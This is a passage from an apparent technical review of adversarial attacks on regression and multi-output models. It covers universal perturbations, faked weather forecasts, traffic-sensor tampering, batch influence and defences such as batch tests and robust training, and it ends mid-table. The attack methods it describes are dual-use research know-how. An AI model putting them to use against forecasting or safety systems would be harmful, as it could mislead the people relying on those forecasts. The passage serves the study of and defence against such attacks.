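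On image classifiers, a shared perturbation worked almost as well on new images as on the images used to build it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 images and let them change each colour value by up to 10 out of 255. The perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled the network on 80.8% of those images and 78.9% of 50,000 new ones. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the new images.

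Their method goes through the images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the method adds the smallest further change that moves that image across a decision boundary. The singular-vector method needs far fewer images. Against the VGG-19 network, Khrulkov and Oseledets achieved a fooling rate of 56% with 16 images and about 60% with 64, again measured on 50,000 images. They estimate that the earlier method needs about 3,000 images to do as well.

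The records used to build the perturbation have to resemble the records under attack. Mopuri and colleagues repeated the earlier method against GoogLeNet, but built the perturbation from a collection of photographs of places instead of objects. The fooling rate fell from about 79% to 28%.

### Distances from a photograph

In the first of three regression studies, Mopuri and colleagues attack two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates the distance to every point in a single photograph. They add the same perturbation, again limited to 10 out of 255, to 697 test images of street scenes. Each image yields many predictions, but the attacker's main restriction is that the perturbation can't depend on the image.

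Their method feeds the perturbation into the network, measures how strongly each convolutional layer responds, and adjusts the perturbation to maximise the product of these responses. It doesn't use the gradient of the predicted distances. The false responses are meant to accumulate from layer to layer until the final estimate is wrong. The simplest version needs no images. A second version adds the perturbation to random noise with the same average and range as real photographs, and a third adds it to 10,000 photographs from the training data.

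The table shows the root mean squared error in metres and the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The two versions use different networks, ResNet50 and VGG.

| Perturbation | ResNet50: RMSE | Within 1.25 | VGG: RMSE | Within 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 83% | 5.93 | 80% |
| Random noise | 5.58 | 83% | 5.95 | 80% |
| Built without images | 6.60 | 69% | 6.63 | 70% |
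| Built with noise | 9.06 | 46% | 6.99 | 66% |
| Built with photographs | 10.98 | 71% | 10.59 | 71% |

Random perturbations of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern. Building the pattern with photographs nearly doubled the RMSE of both versions of the model, raising it above the 8.10 obtained by always predicting the average distances in the training data.

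Building the perturbation from noise instead of photographs caused a smaller RMSE but put more pixels outside the factor of 1.25. Mopuri and colleagues explain that the perturbation from photographs affects fewer pixels but distorts them badly. It often makes the network miss nearby objects and predict a large distance in their place. That is probably the worse failure for a car, even though this perturbation's generalised fooling rate on ResNet50 is only 24%, compared with 48% for the one from noise.

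The attack never aims at the distances directly, so an attacker who did might cause larger errors.

### Transmission power in a radio network

Millán Santos and colleagues use the stacked gradients more directly. They simulate a mobile network of four cells with five phones each. A small neural network takes the 40 coordinates of the 20 phones and predicts how much power a cell's base station should give each of its phones. An attack succeeds if the predicted powers add up to more than 500 milliwatts, the base station's limit.

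The attacker computes the gradient of the total power for 1,500 random training records, stacks these gradients into a matrix, and finds its top right singular vector. Because the limit is on the largest change to any coordinate, they keep only the sign of each entry and multiply it by ε. The resulting perturbation succeeded on up to 60% of 500 test records that weren't used to build it. Changing the number of records used to build it altered the success rate by only about 3% either way. Separate perturbations for each record did better, as expected, and random ones did far worse.

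The singular vector doesn't quite fit this goal. The attacker wants the total power to rise, but the singular vector maximises the squared deviations, and its exact opposite does equally well by that measure. In the three-record example, the singular vector raises the signed total by 0.84 and its opposite lowers it by 0.84. The printed algorithm doesn't check which of the two it has found. Millán Santos and colleagues run it about 50 times with different random records and keep the perturbation that causes the most failures, which probably solves the problem in practice. Following the signs of the summed gradient would be simpler and, to first order, optimal under this limit.

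If the best of the 50 runs was chosen using the test set, the 60% success rate is also slightly optimistic. The paper doesn't specify which records were used for that choice.

They also adapted the one-by-one method from image classifiers, replacing the decision boundary with the power limit. It succeeded less often than the stacked gradients and took eight times as long, at 2,886 seconds per cell.

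The networks were easier to attack when they had learned a more advanced transmission scheme that takes interference into account. Millán Santos and colleagues attribute this to the networks' predictions on unperturbed inputs, which are already so close to 500 milliwatts that a small change is enough for the attack to succeed. The higher success rate therefore doesn't show that these networks respond more strongly to the perturbation.

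### Steering and speed

The most recent of the three, *UniAda*, appeared in 2026, although the manuscript dates from 2023. It attacks driving models that output both steering and acceleration, to make the car turn right and speed up. The paper converts acceleration into a change in speed. The perturbation may change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255 in simulated videos and up to 5 in real ones. The table gives the average deviations in the intended direction over seven videos per model.

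| Model | Videos | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

MotionTransformer's steering moved much less, even with the looser limit. The paper suggests this is because the model also receives images of optical flow (the apparent movement between frames), which the attack left unchanged.

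*UniAda* builds a new perturbation for each video and measures its effect on the same frames, so these results don't show that the perturbations work on unseen records. The videos have only 15 to 66 frames, so some of the effect may come from fitting the perturbation to them. Even if the frames' gradients were unrelated, a common perturbation could achieve about a quarter of the effect of separate perturbations on 15 frames, and about an eighth on 66. Frames from one video look alike, so their gradients probably largely agree, but they might not agree with gradients from a different street. The study is best read as a test of an attacker who already has the recording.

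The paper compares its attack with two that compute a separate perturbation for every frame. On CILRS, the common perturbation moved the steering by 29.2°, while the separate ones moved it by only 16.6° and 1.0°. Under the same limit, a common perturbation can't be stronger than the best separate ones, because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each frame can also choose the same one every time. The strongest separate attack therefore moves the steering by at least 29.2°, so the two separate searches stopped far short of their maximum.

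The same reasoning applies to a further test, in which the attack on CILRS targeted only steering. The deviation fell from 29.2° to 23.7°, and *UniAda* concludes that the patterns for steering and speed complement each other. But the strongest possible attack on steering alone must cause at least as much steering error as one that also has to affect speed. Adding the speed goal may have helped the search leave a poor local maximum, but it can't have made a larger steering error possible.

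### Does it work on another model?

If a common perturbation also worked on other models, an attacker could use it without access to the records or the model under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) notes that common perturbations transfer between models better than perturbations made for single images.

How often a perturbation built for one image classifier fools others varies widely. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built for VGG-19 fooled that network on 78% of images and five others on 54% to 74%. Their perturbation for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 84% of images but other networks on about 50% or less. In the experiments by Khrulkov and Oseledets, the perturbation for VGG-19 fooled ResNet50 slightly more often than the one built for ResNet50 did (47% compared with 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suspect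 that different networks all learn to detect edges, which the perturbations resemble.

A perturbation transfers more easily between similar networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports results for a perturbation that an existing method built for AlexNet and VGG-16 together. It fooled VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, on 46% of images, but ResNet-152 on only 20%.

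For regression models, there is less evidence on transfer, and it is more mixed. When Millán Santos and colleagues built the perturbation on a larger substitute network, its highest success rate fell from 60% to 40%, which still makes it a serious attack. *UniAda* finds only weak transfer from CILRS to CILR, although the two models were trained on the same data and differ mainly in that CILRS has an extra part that predicts speed.

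Stereo depth models estimate depth by comparing the views of two cameras, and two papers from 2025 report conflicting results on whether a printed pattern that fools one such model also fools others. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* attacks four successive stages of these models. Each attack works on the model it targets but barely affects others, and existing techniques for improving transfer don't help. *DepthVanish* reports strong transfer, with some weaker results on one of its two sets of street scenes. Both papers study the same task, so the design of the pattern may matter as much as the models. An attacker with only a substitute model therefore can't be sure that a common perturbation will work on the target.

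## What happens when many predictions depend on one input?

A weather model takes one description of today's atmosphere and returns a forecast for every point on a map. Similarly, a traffic model returns a forecast for every sensor in a road network, and a colourisation network returns a colour for every pixel of a grey photograph. An attacker who falsifies such an input adds a single perturbation e, which causes the deviations in all the outputs. To first order, these deviations are Je, where each row of the Jacobian J is the gradient of one output. The calculation is the same as for a common perturbation added to many records, with J in place of the matrix of the records' gradients.

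### Why the attacker can't have every worst case at once

Let Dₖ be the largest absolute deviation that any allowed perturbation can cause in output k. For every allowed e,

|d₁(e)| + … + |dₘ(e)| ≤ D₁ + … + Dₘ,

because no term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right. This is true of the best e as well, so the joint maximum is at most the sum of the separate maxima. The proof works for any model and any limit. When each record has its own budget, the attacker always reaches the bound by combining the best perturbations for the separate records. With a shared input, they reach it only if a single e is the worst case for every output.

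Suppose two outputs have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the perturbation has an ℓ2 limit of 1. The attacker can move either output by 1, so the separate maxima add up to 2. A perturbation (a, b) moves the outputs by a and b, and |a| + |b| is largest when |a| and |b| are both 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the joint maximum is √2 ≈ 1.41. With 100 outputs whose gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the joint maximum is 10, while the separate maxima add up to 100. For a linear model with m outputs under an ℓ2 limit, the sum of the separate maxima is at most √m times the joint maximum.

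The result depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 1, the perturbation (1, 1) moves both outputs by the full 1, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one off against the other. Under an ℓ1 limit of 1, the total deviation is at most 1. If the attacker cares only about the largest deviation, sharing the input doesn't reduce it, because they can target the most sensitive output and ignore the rest.

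An attacker may also want to change one output without changing the others, so that the rest of the forecast looks normal. Suppose the forecasts for two neighbouring towns have gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the attack has an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. The best attack on the first town moves its forecast by 0.5 but also moves the second town's by 0.48. To keep the second forecast fixed, the attacker has to move at right angles to (4, 3), along (−3, 4)/5, which changes the first forecast by only 0.14. In general, the attacker can achieve only a fraction sin θ of the full effect, where θ is the angle between the gradients, so it is harder to falsify just one of two outputs when their gradients point in similar directions.

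### The Jacobian attack of 2018

Balda and colleagues studied the version of this problem in which the attacker wants a large sum of squared deviations. If the clean output is about right, the task is to

maximise ‖Je‖₂² over all e with ‖e‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The framework is presented as convex programming, which can mislead here because the attacker has to maximise a convex function. Convex functions are easy to minimise, but they can have a separate peak at every corner of the allowed region, which makes them harder to maximise.

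The problem still has a simple solution under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit. Under ℓ2, the best e is again the direction that J stretches most, scaled to length ε. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input variable whose column of J is longest. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The best perturbation changes each variable by +ε or −ε, but with k variables there are 2ᵏ combinations of signs.

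Balda and colleagues therefore choose the signs greedily. They sort the columns by length, give the longest a plus sign, then give each further column the sign that brings it closer to the direction of the sum so far. This is fast but can miss the maximum. With columns (10, 0), (1, 9) and (−5, 5) and ε = 1, the greedy rule gives the signs +, + and −, so the sum is (16, 4) and its sum of squares is 272. The signs +, − and − give (14, −14) and a larger sum of squares, 392.

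Large outputs cause another problem because they make J very large. For a network that turns one 680 × 480 colour image into another, J has around 800 billion entries by the paper's estimate. The paper's alternative follows the gradient of the total squared error in small steps, which avoids storing J.

These attacks were tested on three image networks. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, so the correct output is the input. The one for handwritten digits removed random noise but not the attacker's perturbation. The one for small colour photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, did much more harm than random changes to 100 pixels. The third network, which colours grey photographs, was highly sensitive. An attack that recomputed the gradient at each step lowered the quality of its output by more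 than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error grew more than tenfold.

Each result averages only 20 images, so the experiments are best read as an early demonstration that such attacks work. The average error over an image also doesn't show whether the attack changed every colour slightly or ruined one corner.

### False storms

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a much larger model developed by Google. GenCast takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and predicts the state 12 hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next 12 hours, and so on. Each state contains more than five million numbers on a grid of 65,160 points.

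The attacker chooses a region and a quantity to raise or lower. To fake a storm over London, for example, they maximise the lowest wind speed predicted in the area, so every grid point there has to become windy. This requires a gradient through the whole forecast, which is difficult because GenCast starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it about 40 times. Imgrund and colleagues use only two refinements, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, and draw new levels for each of the attack's 50 rounds.

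The attack has a pooled budget, shared across grid points instead of records. For each weather variable, the perturbation must average zero over the globe, and its standard deviation must not exceed ε. The highest ε is 0.25% of the background error, which is the typical error of the short-range forecast used in estimating the current weather. This limit is strict, since even using the whole budget for one variable at a single grid point would change the value there by only about √65,160 × 0.25% ≈ 64% of the typical error. The limit applies to the size of the changes and allows the perturbation to alter every grid point, although the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

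The attack targeted forecasts for 100 large cities two days ahead. At the highest ε, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, the temperature by 24.6°C, and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. About a third of that ε was enough to push wind and temperature past the threshold for an extreme event, and an even smaller ε was enough for rainfall.

Such small errors can have such a large effect because the two input states contain over ten million numbers. As with the EEG recordings, having so many variables makes a deliberate attack more effective than random noise, here by a factor of about √10,000,000 ≈ 3,200. That factor assumes a nearly linear model, so it is only a rough guide for GenCast.

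The attack's effect also depended on the quality of the search. When Imgrund and colleagues used the cruder approximation from GenCast's training, the attack achieved only 59% of its full effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

They also hid real events. In one case they tried to remove the eastern part of the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast. The attack removed the adjacent parts too, and the altered forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea in the middle of a record-breaking summer. Part of this is overshoot, because the attack aimed to make the temperature as low as possible. Imgrund and colleagues suggest aiming for a specific temperature instead. But one would expect the effect to spread to other areas when neighbouring outputs have similar gradients.

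Another test required two outputs to move in opposite directions. For Hurricane Katrina, the attack lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans, where the storm came ashore in 2005, and raised it at another place. The predicted path moved away from the city. This shows that the gradients at the two places differed enough to allow opposite changes, but a test on one storm can't show how often such an attack would work.

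The attacker in these tests knows the model completely, which is realistic because developers publish the leading weather models. A bigger assumption is that the attacker can alter the finished grid. A real attacker would tamper with one satellite's readings, which the weather service would then combine with readings from many other sources. Imgrund and colleagues chose a small ε to allow for this, but they did not simulate the combining step, which may weaken the attack.

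### Changing one place on the map

Side effects can reveal an attack, so Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, try to change a forecast in one place and leave the rest intact. Their example is someone who fakes a forecast of heavy rain over Iowa to move agricultural markets.

The attacker first draws up a target map, which equals the clean forecast everywhere except around the chosen place and time. They then minimise

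(RMS difference between the attacked forecast and the target map) + λ × (weighted size of the perturbation),

with a limit ε on the change to any one input value. Because the target map covers all the outputs, an unwanted change elsewhere counts against the attack just as a miss at the target does.

FABLE differs from earlier attacks in the weights in the second term. It applies a wavelet transform along time, latitude and longitude. The transform replaces each pair of neighbouring values a and b with (a + b)/√2, which describes the broad pattern, and (a − b)/√2, which describes fine detail. FABLE's penalty weights detail that varies in all three directions by 0.2 and components that are smooth in two of them by 0.8. The perturbation therefore consists mostly of fine detail, which does less to disturb the natural similarity between neighbouring places and days.

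Deng and colleagues tested FABLE on two networks. One uses 12 days of data to predict daily temperature or rainfall for the next 12 days at 1,320 locations in North America, and the attacker targets one of ten cities. The other predicts temperature or solar radiation for the next three days at 2,048 points around the globe. The temperature targets were 9 to 10 degrees above or below the clean forecast. The researchers compared FABLE with random noise, a one-step gradient attack and three iterative attacks, all adapted to aim for the same target map.

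The table shows results for FABLE, ALA (an iterative attack originally designed for renewable energy forecasts) and random noise. Each cell gives the sum of absolute errors at the target, then the sum everywhere else, both in standard deviations of the weather variable.

| Forecast | FABLE | ALA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.37 / 1.31 | 0.36 / 2.40 | 2.22 / 288 |
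| Rainfall, North America | 69.4 / 60.9 | 63.0 / 146.8 | 69.0 / 5,143 |
| Temperature, global | 3.05 / 21.6 | 0.63 / 14.5 | 37.6 / 6,237 |
| Solar radiation, global | 3.87 / 34.1 | 1.52 / 40.4 | 61.7 / 13,700 |

On North American temperature, FABLE hits the target about as well as ALA, with roughly half the error elsewhere. On global temperature, ALA is better both at the target and away from it, although Deng and colleagues describe FABLE's side effects as consistently smaller. The difference away from the target is tiny in practice, because an error of 21.6 spread over more than 24,000 outputs is about 0.02 degrees per output.

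The rainfall result is much weaker than the rankings in the paper suggest. FABLE misses its target by as much as random noise does, and even the best method's error is less than 10% below that of noise. One reason may be that the false rainfall set as the target could be as high as the highest value in the data, and the network may never predict that much rain, whatever its input.

FABLE's clearest advantage is that it changes the input least on all four forecasts. For global temperature, the average change is 0.0087 standard deviations, or about 0.2 degrees, compared with 0.4 degrees for ALA. The penalty keeps the changes this small, since the limit ε was set at 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than 50 degrees for global temperature. A heavier penalty might have been a better choice. On North American temperature, making λ ten times as large cut the average change by four fifths and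 raised the error at the target by only 17%.

The attack requires white-box access, and Deng and colleagues have not tested whether a perturbation made for one model works on another. The networks they attack also each receive only one weather variable. An attacker who falsified temperature in a full weather model would have to keep it consistent with pressure, humidity and wind.

### A few sensors in a road network

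A graph neural network that forecasts traffic passes information along the roads, so its forecast for one sensor depends on the readings of neighbouring sensors and, after several layers, of sensors further away. An attacker who falsifies the readings of a few sensors can therefore also make the forecasts for other sensors less accurate.

The attacker also has to work without the true values. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an attack at 11:30 that follows the gradient of the true error would need the traffic readings from 11:35. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) replaces those future readings with the model's own forecast and adds a little random noise so that the gradient isn't zero.

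Liu and colleagues' attack first computes how strongly the error responds to each sensor's readings and selects the top 10% of sensors. It then perturbs only those sensors' readings, in five gradient steps. On data from 325 sensors around San Francisco Bay, this raised the mean absolute error over the whole network from 1.98 to 6.13. They report a degradation of 67.8%, dividing the increase by the error under attack. Relative to the clean error, the increase is 211%.

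The damage clearly spreads beyond the attacked sensors. Across all sensors, the average deviation from the clean forecast was 5.16 mph. If only the forecasts for the attacked tenth had changed, they would have had to change by about 52 mph on average. In a separate illustration with randomly chosen sensors, Liu and colleagues also report accuracy losses of up to 47% at neighbouring sensors.

Choosing the right sensors helped the attack only slightly. With the same perturbation method but random sensors, the error was 5.90, so the selection added about 6% to the damage. On a second data set, from Los Angeles, the clean error was 6.35. The strongest version of the attack raised it to 7.94, compared with 7.90 for simpler ways of choosing sensors. One reason may be that the selection rule discards negative gradients, even though a sensor with a large negative gradient is just as useful to an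 attacker, who can lower its reading instead of raising it.

The perturbations were also very large. Speeds were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.5. When Liu and colleagues loosened this limit further, the error eventually fell slightly, so the search must have missed the worst case at those settings.

An attacker without access to the model did less damage but still more than doubled the error. Using a substitute network, Liu and colleagues raised it from 1.98 to 4.56, compared with 4.24 for randomly chosen sensors.

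They also prove an upper bound on the squared change in the network's output,

(λβC)^(2L) × ε² × η,

where η is the number of attacked sensors, C the largest number of connections at any sensor, L the number of layers, and λ and β describe the network's weights and activation function. The bound grows in proportion to the number of attacked sensors but exponentially with the number of layers, since each layer passes a false reading on to more neighbours. It is probably far too loose to predict actual damage. With λβ = 1, five connections and four layers, the first factor is already 390,625.

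### Several targets for one record

A model of tabular data can also predict several numbers, such as a house's price and the time it will take to sell. In *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?*, Choi (2025) proposes to test whether predicting both together makes the model easier to attack than predicting only one. The test would use linear models, for which the best attack can be computed exactly. The attacker would try to move the first output to a chosen value while keeping the second unchanged. Choi hypothesizes that models trained on several targets together predict better but are less robust. The proposal contains no results.

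If the coefficients for the price stay the same, adding a second output can't make the price easier to move, because D₁ depends only on the first gradient. Having to keep the second output fixed makes the attack harder. Any extra weakness must therefore come from training, which may produce different coefficients when both targets are fitted together.

The attacker's goal matters a lot in reduced-rank regression, one of the methods Choi plans to test. In the most extreme case, a rank of one, the gradients of all the outputs are parallel. An attacker then can't change the predicted price without also changing the predicted time to sell, so the attack Choi describes fails completely. But an attacker who wants both outputs to be as wrong as possible can achieve a total error equal to the sum of the separate maxima, because the same perturbation is the worst case for each.

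### Records in the same batch

When a system processes records together, one person's record can affect other people's predictions. Some systems rescale each batch of records by the batch's own average. In test-time adaptation, the system adjusts the model itself to the new, unlabelled records. In both cases, the whole batch acts as a single input, so the proof that a joint attack splits into separate attacks no longer applies.

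Suppose a model subtracts the batch average from an input variable and multiplies the result by 5. In a batch of four records, an attacker raises the variable in their own record by 0.4, which raises the average by 0.1. Their prediction rises by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the other three each fall by 0.5. The absolute deviations add up to 3. With a fixed average, only the attacker's prediction would have moved, by 2.

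An attacker can change a record's prediction without being able to alter that record. If they control the other three records and raise each by 0.4, the average rises by 0.3 and the fourth prediction falls by 1.5. Changing only the fourth record by 0.4 would move its prediction by the same amount. The two effects are equal in a batch of any size, provided the attacker controls all the other records. Raising all four records by the same amount would shift every prediction of an ordinary linear model, but here it changes none of them, because the average rises with the records.

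Test-time adaptation could make the influence stronger, since the attacker's records would change the model's parameters and not just an average. This would in effect be a poisoning attack that affects predictions in the same batch. For regression, however, this kind of arithmetic is the only evidence, since none of the regression studies above tested an attack through a shared batch.

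## How can a joint attack be detected, weakened or ruled out?

If an attacker changes 10,000 records very slightly, every record may still look normal by itself. The operator can test the records as a batch, train a model that responds less to such changes, or prove a limit on the damage they can cause.

### Testing the whole batch

If an input variable has a standard deviation of 1, its average over n independent clean records typically differs from its long-run value by 1/√n, the standard error. An attacker who raises the variable by 0.1 in every record also raises the average by 0.1, which is 0.1√n standard errors. If the operator sounds an alarm when the average is more than three standard errors from its long-run value, about one clean batch in 370 will trigger it by chance.

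| Records in the batch | Shift in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 3 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 10 | practically 100% |

The test is useless with 25 records and almost always right with 10,000. But collecting 900 hourly readings takes over five weeks, and by then the operator has acted on most of the forecasts.

The same test works on predictions. The earlier attack raises 10,000 house valuations by €1,000 each. If valuations have a standard deviation of €100,000, the standard error of their average is also €1,000, so the attack will probably go unnoticed. The operator can detect it more easily by getting a second valuation of each house from a source the attacker can't reach. If the differences between the two valuations have a standard deviation of €20,000, the standard error of the average difference is only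 €200, and the attack shifts that average by five standard errors.

Every such test needs a trusted reference. If the usual average is estimated from m trusted records, the standard error grows to √(1/n + 1/m). With 100 trusted records, it is about 0.1 even for a batch of 10,000, so a shift of 0.1 is again only one standard error. The reference must also be free of tampering, so a thermometer's past readings can't be used if someone tampered with it on the day it was installed.

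A real change, such as a heat wave or a housing boom, can also move the average, and the test can't distinguish this from an attack. Even in normal times, records are correlated because they share causes. If the correlation between records were only 0.01, an operator who wrongly assumed independence would get an alarm on about three in four clean batches of 10,000 records.

Attackers who want large absolute errors can avoid the test of the average by raising the variable in half of the records and lowering it in the other half. If they choose the halves at random, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.01. For normally distributed data, the standard error of the variance is about √(2/n), so the operator needs 180,000 records for this rise to equal three standard errors, compared with 900 for a shift in one direction.

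Other tests compare whole distributions. The energy distance, for example, is twice the average distance between a record in the batch and one in the reference, minus the average distance within each set. Suppose the reference values are −1 and 1 and the batch values are −2 and 2. Both averages are zero, but the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 2 − 1 = 1. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the operator compares it with the distances obtained by repeatedly pooling the two sets and splitting them at random. Such a test can detect changes that leave the average the same, but detecting small changes still requires many records.

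Batch tests also miss attacks concentrated on a few records. Changing one record in a batch of 10,000 by five standard deviations moves the batch average by only a twentieth of a standard error. Checking each record separately is much better at catching such a change.

An attacker who knows the test can treat it as one more constraint. In the three-record example, a check on the input averages lowered the worst total of absolute deviations only from 1.2 to 1.08. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) warn that new attacks may defeat any defence without a proof, and cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on bypassing ten detection methods. A test still limits an attacker who evades it. For example, a uniform shift of 10,000 records can be at most about 0.03 standard deviations if it is to stay within three standard errors.

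### Learning against an attacker who moves second

An operator can also prepare for the attack while training the model, by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game. In such a game, one player commits to a choice, and the other sees it and responds. The learner chooses the model's coefficients first, and the attacker then changes the records. The learner looks for coefficients that will still give small errors after the attacker's best response.

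Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, studied an early version with several learners and one attacker. The learners might be companies that each train a linear model to rate files for malware, while the attacker sends the same files to all of them. The attacker has a target prediction z for each record and minimises the squared distance of every model's prediction from z, plus a penalty of λ times the squared size of the perturbation. The perturbation has no fixed size limit.

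The best response has a closed form. If k learners all use the same coefficients β, the attacker moves each prediction towards its target by the fraction

k‖β‖² / (λ + k‖β‖²).

With ‖β‖ = 2 and λ = 4, the predictions move half of the way to the attacker's target if there is one learner and 83% of the way if there are five. More learners make a larger perturbation worthwhile because it shifts all of their predictions but is penalized only once in the attacker's objective.

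The attacker transforms a whole table of records, but the objective and the cost are both sums over records, so the best change to one record doesn't depend on the others. The attack is joint because each altered record feeds several models.

The learners' exact game is hard to solve, so Tong and colleagues replace each learner's cost with a simpler expression, intended as an upper bound. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every learner minimises

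‖y − Xβ‖² + c‖β‖⁴, with c = p(k+1)‖z − y‖² / (2λ²).

X is the table of training records, y and z are the lists of true and target values, and p is the probability that a record is under attack. Anticipating the attacker again amounts to penalizing large coefficients. The penalty grows with the number of learners and with the distance between the target and true values.

Tong and colleagues also claim that this expression equals the worst squared error over a certain set of changes to the data, but their proof leaves out the cross term from squaring a sum. The true worst case is (‖r‖ + √c‖β‖²)², where r is the list of residuals. For the earlier pair of records with residuals 3 and 4 and ‖β‖ = 2, and with c = 1/16, it is (5 + 1)² = 36, while the expression gives 26. The bound used to simplify the game omits a similar term, although that term is zero if the residuals average zero and every target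 is equally far above the truth. The penalty may still be useful, but its guarantee is weaker than the paper claims.

They tested the method with five learners on red wine scores, Boston house prices and risk scores for PDF files. When the learners knew the attacker's cost, targets and attack probability, the equilibrium model had smaller errors under attack than ordinary least squares, the Lasso or ridge regression, which penalises ‖β‖². It also did well when the learners guessed these quantities wrongly, especially if they overestimated the attacker. Without an attack, the equilibrium model was less accurate than the Lasso on the PDF files, and in the test with wrong guesses it also lost its advantage on the house prices.

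### How many records should the simulated attacker hold?

Benfield and colleagues use a similar game in their 2025 method, but they limit each perturbation by cosine similarity instead of penalising it. Their optimisation problem is bilevel, meaning that it contains the attacker's problem as a constraint. It is also pessimistic, so if several changes serve the attacker equally well, the learner prepares for the one that causes the largest error.

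The learner minimises the mean squared error over the ordinary training records plus the mean squared error over m records held by the simulated attacker. As before, the attacker's problem splits into m separate problems, but the learner must find one set of coefficients for all the records.

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses. A simulated attacker altered a tenth of the test records, aiming for predictions two standard deviations above the true values. The error was lowest when the attacker simulated during training controlled one record for wine (m = 1) and two for houses (m = 2), both with a required similarity of 0.95. When that attacker controlled many more records, the error rose until it was about the same as for ordinary linear regression. Benfield and colleagues conclude that a simulated attacker with too many records has too much influence on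 training, so the model is trained against an unrealistically strong opponent.

This explanation is doubtful because the objective averages over the attacker's records, so together they have the same weight whatever m is. With m = 1, a single wine counts as much as the other 3,900 or so training wines combined, so the result may depend heavily on which wine it is. The house results look noisy too, since values of m from 13 to 23 did almost as well as 2, and a tenth of the test set is only about eight houses.

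The test also favours the defence because, according to the printed formula, the attacker computes the altered test records from an initial set of coefficients rather than those of the finished model. The lower errors therefore show resistance to an attack designed for another model. An attacker who knew the final coefficients could probably do more damage.

### Penalising unstable predictions

For neural networks, a simpler approach is to train them with a penalty on large changes in the prediction. The spectral normalisation that Gupta and colleagues tested applies this penalty layer by layer, while Nguyen and Raff's 2018 method applies it to the model as a whole. For each training record, the 2018 method draws 100 random perturbations and adds the average squared change in the prediction, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training error.

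A regression model's predictions have to vary somewhat between inputs, so the penalty ignores normal changes. If a house and its nearest neighbour in the data differ in price by €10,000, the method penalises only changes of more than €10,000 in the predicted price near that house. The distance to the neighbour also sets the size of the random perturbations.

The table shows mean squared errors with and without the penalty. The attacker could change every normalised variable by up to 0.1, and the attack took ten gradient steps.

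| Prediction | No defence: clean | Attacked | With penalty: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |

On the house prices, the penalty halved the attacked error without measurably raising the clean error. On the CT images, it cut the attacked error by 39% but raised the clean error by 54%. On murders, the attacked error fell sevenfold, but this has little to do with attacks, since the clean error fell just as much. Replacing the squared error with a measure less sensitive to outliers worked nearly as well there. On malware risk, an older penalty on the gradient did better, with an attacked error of 0.157. Nguyen and Raff tuned all the defences against the attack used in the test,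 so a defender who doesn't know the attack's size might see smaller gains.

For a nearly linear model, penalising the average squared effect of random perturbations also weakens the worst perturbation, because that average is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. This works even though random perturbations move predictions much less than an attack does, provided they are large enough to have a noticeable effect.

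The test attacked each record separately, but because the mean squared error is an average over records, the results also estimate the worst joint attack in which each record has its own budget. The penalty may protect less well against an attacker with a pooled budget, which can be divided freely among the records. On most of the data sets, the penalty moved the majority of deviations close to zero and left a smaller number of larger ones. Pooling helps an attacker when sensitivity is uneven like this, because the budget can be concentrated on the records that are still sensitive. Training on pooled attacks, as Bai and colleagues did with classifiers, addresses that case more directly.

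### Training on a distribution of attacks

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) assign probabilities to the ways an attacker might alter a record, rather than preparing for one worst attack. They call this distribution the adversarial channel. During training, the model learns to predict the true value from altered records drawn from this channel.

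Several channels have been tested with Bayesian neural networks. One mixes known attack methods with random settings. Another uses a second neural network to generate the attacks and leaves half of the training records clean. Purification, which was also tested, does not change training. It treats each incoming record as a possibly altered version of some training record and averages the predictions for the likely originals.

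The table shows RMSEs without an attack and under the most damaging of four attacks. Each perturbation had an ℓ2 limit of 2.

| Defence | Wine: clean | Wine: attacked | Energy: clean | Energy: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
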